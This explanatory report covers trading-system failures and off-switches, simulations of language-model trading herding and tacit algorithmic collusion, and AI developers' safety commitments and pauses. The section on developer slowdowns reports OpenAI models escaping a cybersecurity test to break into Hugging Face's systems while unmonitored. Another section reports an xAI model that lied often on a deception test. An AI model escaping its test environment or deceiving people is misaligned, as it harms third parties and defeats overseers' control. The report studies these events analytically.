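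"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimated that races between high-speed trading firms to act first on new price information cost investors about half a basis point, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. That is around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The sum is large for the few firms that share it, while almost no investor would notice the loss, which helps explain why the races continue. The main American and European stock exchanges still match most orders continuously, which lets the fastest firm trade first.

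The race also affected safety, because checking an order takes time. Before 2010 some American brokers let clients send orders to exchanges in the broker's name without checks, a practice called naked access. Aite Group, a consultancy, estimated that it made up 38% of American share trading in 2009. A broker that checked orders was slower and could lose clients to one that didn't.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American market regulator, proposed its market access rule in January 2010 and adopted it that November. The rule requires every broker to run automatic checks that block orders that exceed set limits or look like mistakes. Since the rule covered all brokers, none of them lost clients by obeying it.

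### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, with the American stock market already down for the day, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, reports that the company used a fixed algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it sold.

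Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts, but they didn't want to keep them and began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The algorithm could not distinguish this trading from real demand, so it sold faster as volume rose. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

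At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.

By then the panic had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, and others shut theirs down by hand. Each firm was sensibly protecting itself, but together they removed most of the buyers. Sell orders were filled at placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly traded for a cent. At one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, about 9%. By 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

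The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, but they did not cancel sales at half price. Many of the losers were small investors with standing orders to sell if a share fell below a certain price. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said the crash had triggered more than $2 billion of these orders. She calculated that small investors lost over $200 million if the orders went through at an average of 10% below the closing price.

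People still disagree about what caused the flash crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the fastest traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days, which suggests that they didn't start the crash, but also that their programs weren't designed to stop one. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with large orders he meant to cancel, though it isn't clear how much he contributed to the crash.

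None of these explanations requires anyone to have knowingly endangered the market for profit. But a firm's own off-switch did not protect the market. The firm could use it to avoid a loss and make the crash worse for everyone else, whereas the exchange's five-second pause stopped all buyers and sellers.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange started a program for small investors' orders, and Knight had written software to take part from the first day. The SEC's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what went wrong.

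A technician installed the new code on seven servers and missed the eighth. The code reused a signal that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When customers' orders arrived at the eighth server, the signal switched on the old function. Knight had moved the counter that used to stop the function when an order was complete, so the function kept buying and selling.

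Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the engineers guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too. The engineers took about 45 minutes to stop it. By then Knight had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and held several billion dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

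Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the firms on the other side of the remaining trades kept their gains. Knight's share price fell by about three quarters in two days. A group of investors rescued it with $400 million in return for most of the company, and a rival acquired it the next year.

Nearly all the harm fell on Knight's owners, who had a strong reason to want a working off-switch. The market access rule had also, in effect, required one since 2011. But Knight hadn't connected its financial limits to the software that sent the orders, and it didn't require a second person to check software installations. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case under the rule.

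Nobody at Knight had recognised the danger, so this was not a case of incentives overriding a safety concern. But it counts against the claim that companies will be careful when they have to pay for their own failures, as do Boeing's losses on the 737 MAX. A firm can only respond to a risk that its managers have noticed, and looking for errors in software that seems to work takes time and money.

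### Circuit breakers and kill functions

After the crash of 1987, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall sharply. The Flash Crash wasn't deep enough to trigger them. In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading for five minutes if a share's price moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges later replaced these with limits on how far a share's price can move before trading pauses. They also lowered the thresholds for the whole market, so a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes and a 20% fall ends it for the day. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7% breaker stopped trading on four days, and trading resumed each time.

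Circuit breakers can also do harm. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors had a reason to sell after a 5% fall, before the market closed. The circuit breaker closed the market twice in four days, and the government then suspended the system.

Since January 2018, European law has gone further than circuit breakers by requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders on every exchange. A kill function would have helped Knight, but it couldn't have reversed completed trades. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so even a quick response would have left it with sizable losses.

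A mistake at Citigroup in London shows how much these controls help. In May 2022 a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, and the rest went to a selling algorithm. It sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices across Europe briefly fell. British regulators later fined the bank £61.6 million. The controls were poor, since they let through $189 billion of an impossible order, but automatic checks and a person who could cancel the order kept the damage far below what it might have been.

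Regulators have required off-switches on very profitable trading systems, and the industry has tolerated them. Most of these requirements followed a failure. The market access rule is a partial exception, since the SEC proposed it before the Flash Crash.

But these safeguards are cheap. A 15-minute pause costs a trading firm very little, and all its rivals have to stop too. Batch auctions would take away much of the $5 billion a year that fast firms compete for, and the largest exchanges haven't adopted them for ordinary trading. The speed race mainly causes expense rather than danger, so this isn't quite a test of safety. Still, it suggests that the industry's acceptance of off-switches is weak evidence of how it would treat a rule that removed the profit itself.

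### When many traders use similar models

A fund that uses a language model to trade will normally choose the best one it can get. If every fund does this, they may all make the same mistakes, much as the rating agencies did about house prices before 2008.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether better models behave more alike. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each model's response that simply followed the gap between a share's price and its true value. Then they compared what was left, which might reflect recent price trends or the tone of the news. If *N* models each have leftover behaviour with variance *σ*², and the average correlation between them is *ρ*, the variance of their average is

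(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first part shrinks as more models join, because independent quirks cancel out, but the second part stays the same. In the experiment, one model had a variance of 0.021. A hundred unrelated models would have reduced this to about 0.0002, but with the correlation Ross and colleagues measured, no number of models could reduce it below 0.010.

More capable pairs of models were more alike, and it made no clear difference whether both came from the same company. If that holds up, a regulator couldn't remove the risk just by making sure banks bought their AI from different suppliers. The evidence is limited, though, because seven models make only 21 pairs.

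Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which a share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Language models traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The more language models there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were language models, the price differed from the true value by about $1.30 to $2.10 on average, depending on the model.

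The result reversed when every language model received eight false comments each round that the share was worth 25% to 30% less than it seemed. The average gap then grew to between five and seven times the baseline as more language models joined. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

This test was harsh because real traders rarely see eight unanimous comments and nothing else, and the comments told the models to trade on the lower value. Other simulations are more reassuring about ordinary conditions. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models priced an asset close to its true value and were less likely than people to create bubbles, but their strategies also varied less. IOSCO reports that some firms expect real models, data and uses to vary enough to prevent herding, and that nobody has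 enough data to settle the question.

The incentive problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Suppose a fund could make the market slightly safer by choosing a model that was a little worse but unlike everyone else's. The fund would earn lower returns, and almost all of the benefit would go to other people. Each fund could also test its own model thoroughly, find nothing wrong with it, and still add to systemic risk because its model is similar to the others.

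### Collusion without an agreement

Trading algorithms might also learn to cooperate at everyone else's expense. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for every share.

| | Final price | Profit for each trader |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4,000 shares | $108 | $16,000 |
| Both buy 3,000 shares | $106 | $18,000 |
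| One buys 4,500, the other 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both traders would gain by holding back. Human traders who agreed to do so would be breaking the law in many countries. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated markets in which simple learning algorithms repeatedly faced this kind of choice. The algorithms couldn't communicate and hadn't been told to cooperate, but they learned to trade cautiously enough to earn more than they would have by competing.

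This happened in two ways. In the first, there was little random trading, so the algorithms could tell fairly clearly from the price whether someone had bought too much. They learned to respond to a suspicious price by trading aggressively for a while, which made buying too much unprofitable. The researchers call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

They call the other way "artificial stupidity". When there was a lot of random trading, an algorithm that placed a large order sometimes lost money through bad luck. It then rated large orders as a poor choice and stopped placing them, so it never corrected this mistake. Because all the algorithms learned in the same way, they all traded too cautiously, and this shared caution was profitable.

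Other investors are worse off in both cases. In the example above, the price stops at $106 instead of $108, so everyone learns less from it about what the share is worth. Competition law would be hard to apply here, since it mostly deals with agreements and there isn't one. A firm's managers might see only that their algorithm was doing well and have no reason to ask why.

Real markets are messier than these simulations, in which algorithms can practise against the same opponents for a very long time. A newcomer with a more aggressive strategy might also break up the arrangement. In 2025, IOSCO found no evidence that firms were using complex AI for trading at scale, so it considered the risk theoretical for now.

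### Who would stop an AI agent?

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said much the same about agents in *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. In April, the Bank had told members of parliament in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that it had not yet seen firms use such AI in a way that would present systemic risk.

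So regulators have a chance to act before a failure this time. Breeden said the Bank was exploring whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is also working with *Project Logos* (2026) from the BIS, an international organisation owned by central banks. The project lets central banks watch language models manage portfolios in a simulated market.

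Regulators have issued mostly advice on newer AI. The Financial Stability Board's 12 recommended practices, finalized in October 2026, are voluntary. IOSCO's toolkit for supervisors, published in May, isn't binding either, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). Older rules still apply, so an agent that sends orders through an American broker has to pass the same automatic checks as any other client.

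The British parliament's Treasury Committee has found this too slow. In January 2026 it accused the regulators of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", Computer Weekly reports. The Bank disagreed and pointed to its tests of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The committee's chair was harsher about the Treasury. She complained that the government's powers over outside suppliers that the financial system can't do without were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A minister said the first decisions about which suppliers to cover would come that year.

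Regulators also lack information. In October 2025 they were still at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), and found it particularly hard to monitor whether firms' systems would move together. Each firm has little reason to monitor this itself, because it learns about its own risk by testing its own system.

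An off-switch for agents would be harder to design than a circuit breaker. If many banks relied on the same model for trading, lending and fraud checks, switching it off could stop all three at once, and there might not be enough trained staff left to take over. It would also be hard to decide when to use the switch. A circuit breaker reacts to a sudden fall in prices, so it would not respond to algorithms that had quietly learned to collude, or to many funds slowly coming to misjudge the same share.

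## What AI developers did when safety had a price

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly written their own safety rules and judged their own compliance. Since 2024, several have had to choose between caution and something they wanted, such as a faster launch, a large customer or a lead over rivals. Their choices differed, and within about a week Anthropic loosened one burdensome promise and kept another.

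### A resignation at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to study how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

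Computing power used by a safety team can't be used to build or run products, so a company faces this tradeoff every day. Leike was well placed to see how OpenAI set its priorities, and he resigned over them. But he didn't describe a product that managers had released despite a specific warning. His statement is therefore evidence of underspending on safety, but only weak evidence of an override, in which people take a particular danger seriously and go ahead for gain.

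### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles the most dangerous capabilities. The first version, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards were in place. OpenAI dropped that scale in April 2025. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

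The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the one-sentence version of this clause, in which OpenAI wrote only that it "may adjust our requirements". It quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extinction risks, among others. The full conditions are stricter than that sentence. But rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause being invoked, because OpenAI's safety advisers take into account the risk that other companies' models already pose when they judge whether a model's safeguards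 are sufficient.

Adopting the clause cost OpenAI nothing and gave it more freedom. It wasn't an override, because writing an exception is different from using it.

Other developers have also tied their promises to what rivals do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the safety measures it described might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same month, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than one already on the market could pass.

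### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further than its rivals in 2023, when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. As quoted by PC Gamer, the policy's safety levels implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) stated more specifically that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, the company would pause training until that security was in place.

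Anthropic replaced this promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promised in May 2025 | What it promised in July 2026 |
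|---|---|---|
| None of them is close | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All those close to it have strong safeguards | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| One is going ahead without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own requirements, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | No promise to delay |
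| It can't tell | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Use its best judgment |

The right-hand column's promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, those that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

The third row shows that a footnote in the 2025 policy already made an exception for when rivals were careless. The bigger change, in the last row, is that Anthropic can now decide whether to pause when it is unsure about its rivals, whereas in 2025 it had to pause. Such uncertainty is common because developers keep their best unreleased work secret.

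The new promises may soon be tested. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expected to build. The company would be bound to delay a highly capable model only if it had clear evidence that no rival would soon have one, or strong evidence that every rival that would soon have one was being careful. The first would be hard to show, because OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The second would require good information about the safeguards at every leading AI company.

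### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests of dangerous capabilities had given less clear results than it had hoped. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were out before the slower laboratory studies finished. Second, government action had been slow, as politicians turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND had concluded that it was "currently not possible" to defend against the most capable states' top-priority hacking operations.

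Elsewhere Anthropic put more weight on competition. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since a worrying result could force a ruinous slowdown, though he didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. His point is a serious objection to strict promises, because they give a company a reason to doubt its own worrying results. Dropping the promise relieves that pressure, but only because a bad result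 no longer forces the company to stop.

The evidence can't fully separate commercial pressure from a changed view of the risk. Unclear tests explain why Anthropic would rewrite its thresholds, but not why it made delays depend on what rivals were doing, which competition explains better.

It is unclear whether the change was an override. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others pressed on, had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before keeping it required a major sacrifice, and the change can't be tied to the release of a particular dangerous model. The change left Anthropic free to make such a release later, but it also reduced trust in the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered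 every AI company's safety promises worthless.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic bases its case on the fact that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards while the rest continue, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research, and the world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued.

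In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, adds that a careful company can raise its rivals' safety standards. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. He rejects a general halt because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes it can be built safely.

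But a company could use this reasoning to justify almost any step, because some rival will always be less careful, or might soon be. Governments can use it too. "We can't pause," the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "because the Chinese won't pause." Gallagher says Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors and suppliers who pay for expensive training wouldn't tolerate promises that cut into returns.

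The strength of the argument depends partly on the kind of harm. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get an AI model to help them make a weapon. One company's safeguards stop 99% of attempts, and its careless rival's stop 90%. If all 1,000 people seek out the weaker model, 100 of them succeed, and the careful company could lower its own safeguards to 91% without making anyone less safe. But if the attempts split evenly between the two models, lowering the safeguards raises the number who succeed from 55 to 95. So the argument holds only if would-be attackers seek out the weakest model, and some of them probably just use the one they already have.

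The argument that a less careful competitor would cause the same harm anyway is weaker for accidents caused by the AI itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If OpenAI had been more careful, a careless competitor wouldn't have caused that break-in instead. Each developer that runs such systems adds its own chance of an accident.

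Someone who expects a rival to lose control of a far more powerful system can reply that only staying ahead will prevent it. That reply gets weaker the more danger the leader's own system adds. In Gan's model, one careful developer does reduce the risk by slowing down, but this can't settle the matter because the model's three developers are equally good at safety, and Anthropic's argument rests on its being better at safety than the others.

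### Launches that strained a company's own rules

Some developers have bent their rules when they couldn't cite a rival's recklessness as a reason. Gallagher, writing about the findings of the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety promises, describes cases at three developers.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework in August 2025 with an unusually clear limit. It would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the model was for writing code, so the limit didn't apply. Gallagher replies that losing control is, if anything, a bigger danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

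This looks more like an override than Anthropic's change of policy does. xAI had seen the score, had named the danger itself, and would have had to delay a product to respect its limit. But there is no evidence that its managers ever took the limit seriously. If they wrote it only to satisfy a pledge made to governments in 2024, they were indifferent to the risk, which may be worse than overriding a concern about it but isn't quite the same.

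In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the company's own framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. OpenAI does mention long-range autonomy in the framework's description of the danger, but the list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company, whether or not the model has that ability. The critics' reading seems better, though OpenAI may have sincerely believed that the model was too limited to be dangerous.

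Google released an improved version of its Deep Think system the same month. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance, but when the Midas Project asked for them, the company pointed to its evaluation of the older model. Google later said additional tests had shown that the new version was safe to launch. If that is true, the company checked the risk but told the public too little about it, which is a much smaller fault than ignoring the risk.

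### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Soon after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic accepted a loss rather than give up another commitment. It refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude, Anthropic's model, and labeled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

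The direct cost was fairly small for a company of Anthropic's size. The contract the department had awarded it in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of the $20 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was reportedly approaching. The label could have cost Anthropic much more if other military suppliers had stopped buying from it to protect their own contracts.

Anthropic also gained downloads, and its app rose to the top of Apple's charts in the days after the refusal. Free downloads don't replace government contracts, and Anthropic could hardly have counted on them beforehand, so they are weak evidence that it refused for commercial reasons. It may have worried about losing staff, many of whom joined because of commitments like these.

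Hours after the Pentagon acted, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified military networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use, including surveillance of US citizens. If the critics are right, Anthropic's refusal mainly changed which company supplied the technology and had less effect on what the military could do with it.

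The argument against pausing unilaterally would predict this result, yet Anthropic refused. So the company doesn't believe that a rival's willingness to do something always makes it acceptable. One possible reason for the difference is that refusing a customer loses a known amount of revenue, whereas a long pause could let a developer's rivals overtake it. Another is that many people think it is wrong to take part in some things even if they will happen regardless, and building a slightly riskier model may not feel like one of them.

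### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its best new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was so good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software first. An outside review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

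On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder describes as the first public model in the Mythos class. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, which made the product less useful to some customers, including honest ones.

Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales, but it gained time to build safeguards, closer ties with the organizations that had early access, and a lot of publicity for a model that most people couldn't buy. A company that is well ahead also loses less by waiting. If rivals were on the trend that Epoch AI measured, they needed about seven months to catch up on hacking ability, so the two-month delay used up less than a third of Anthropic's lead.

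Safety concerns outweighed commercial incentives in April, when Anthropic took the danger seriously and held the model back. The June release is harder to judge. Anthropic had filed a draft for a share sale early that month, which gave it a financial reason to show investors a new product, but it also had new safeguards. The timing proves little, because a company concerned only with safety might have released the model the same week as one concerned only with its share price. Better evidence would be how often people got around the safeguards in tests, and whether Anthropic would have waited longer if the results had been worse.

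### Two slowdowns in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", should set the rules for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The same week, Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. By the end of November both companies had slowed some of their own work.

OpenAI acted first, after the Hugging Face break-in. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It wrote that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring systems added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The Next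 Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped.

OpenAI had selfish reasons for this caution. The escaping models had compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems as well as another company's, and another break-in could have been worse. Those reasons don't make the pause less useful, but they make it weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if all the harm fell on other people.

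The slowdown also tested OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next major model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It kept many of Astra's workloads on hold while it moved them to more secure systems, but let others run under its strictest controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1, and the company released the model that month with stronger safeguards. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explained that the company was still working on a framework to put its new practices into writing. OpenAI may well have kept its promise, because the 2025 wording required a halt only until it had specified suitable safeguards, though OpenAI also judged whether they were suitable.

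Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company put off the public release of its latest model and limited employees' use of it. Amodei wrote that the company's systems for catching misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models needed, and that he might extend the delay in January. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Pushes Back Training of Newest AI Model by Six Weeks* (2026) describes a delay to training instead, but the passages that Johnson quotes are about release and internal use. Amodei called the delays "costly". Much of that cost may come from limiting internal use, since developers increasingly rely on their newest models to help build the next ones.

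These slowdowns weaken the argument against one company pausing alone, at least for short pauses. OpenAI paused for two weeks and a month later released a model that its leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia greeted as a sign that human-level AI was arriving. It plainly hadn't lost the lead. A six-month pause might be different, but neither company has tried one. Johnson reports that Amodei wanted the delay to encourage other developers to call for a larger halt, and that Anthropic wouldn't stand by while competitors passed it.

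Some of Anthropic's researchers think the company is taking an unacceptable risk. Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best.

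If Anthropic's managers shared Hubinger's estimate, they could hardly deny taking the danger seriously. Whether they were overriding safety concerns would then depend on why they kept building AI. People who continue because they sincerely think stopping alone would make things worse aren't acting for gain, even if they are mistaken. But they also profit greatly from that belief, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much this affects their judgment. Amodei is more optimistic, writing that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

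### Did the companies create the race themselves?

The argument against pausing alone would be much weaker if a law made every developer pause together. Tegmark says AI companies spent years stalling such laws. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios in early 2026. He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He thinks they all gave in to the incentives, and that Anthropic is the most striking case only because it had talked the most about safety.

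OpenAI's record gives this charge some support. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which the governor vetoed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says OpenAI has since tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Bores is a critic of the industry, but lobbying against a specific bill is easier to check than a company's motives. A developer's claim that it is trapped by the lack of a common rule is weak if it helped defeat one.

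Anthropic's record is more mixed. It endorsed SB 53, a later California law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Gallagher writes that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it. The detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, so Anthropic did not break the law when, a few weeks later, it dropped its promise to pause.

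Tegmark may overestimate what the companies could have achieved. The Trump administration largely resisted binding rules, and Bessent rejected a pause even after a warning from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Support from the companies would probably have had more effect in 2023 or 2024, when they had less money at stake and governments were still deciding what to do. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs" and government intervention to control the pace of development. It promised concrete proposals soon.

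## Investors, boards and the power to delay a release

A safety team can recommend a delay, but someone with more authority has to order it and the company has to be able to afford it. Both depend partly on investors. Anthropic revealed much about this dependence in autumn 2026, when it published its finances and contracts in order to sell shares to the public.

### How outside money reaches a safety decision

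An AI developer has to pay for computing power before it earns anything from it, so it keeps needing new capital, and investors can attach conditions to that capital. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets. If a delayed release made Anthropic miss a target, it might have to wait for the money just when its sales were weak.

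Anthropic's spending commitments are a second source of pressure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and data centres. Some of these contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Anthropic's customers have made few commitments to it, and 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid for what they used.

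Owning shares gives employees a financial reason to avoid delays. An engineer who holds $5 million of shares loses $250,000 if news of a delay lowers the price by 5%, and that engineer may also run the tests used to decide whether to delay. A listed company also has to publish results every three months. Moving a launch from December to January can turn a good quarter into a disappointing one, even if it barely changes what the company is worth.

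Directors are supposed to take a longer view. American courts rarely second-guess a board that made an informed decision in good faith, although people often assume that the law obliges directors to maximise profit. Directors who delay a product because they fear lawsuits or a ruined reputation are protecting shareholders. But directors of an ordinary company have less legal protection if they give up a lot of profit purely for the sake of outsiders.

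### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had unusual freedom to defy investors. It governed the non-profit that controlled the business, and its directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity. Investors had accepted a cap on their returns, and Microsoft had no seat on the board despite having committed about $13 billion.

On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

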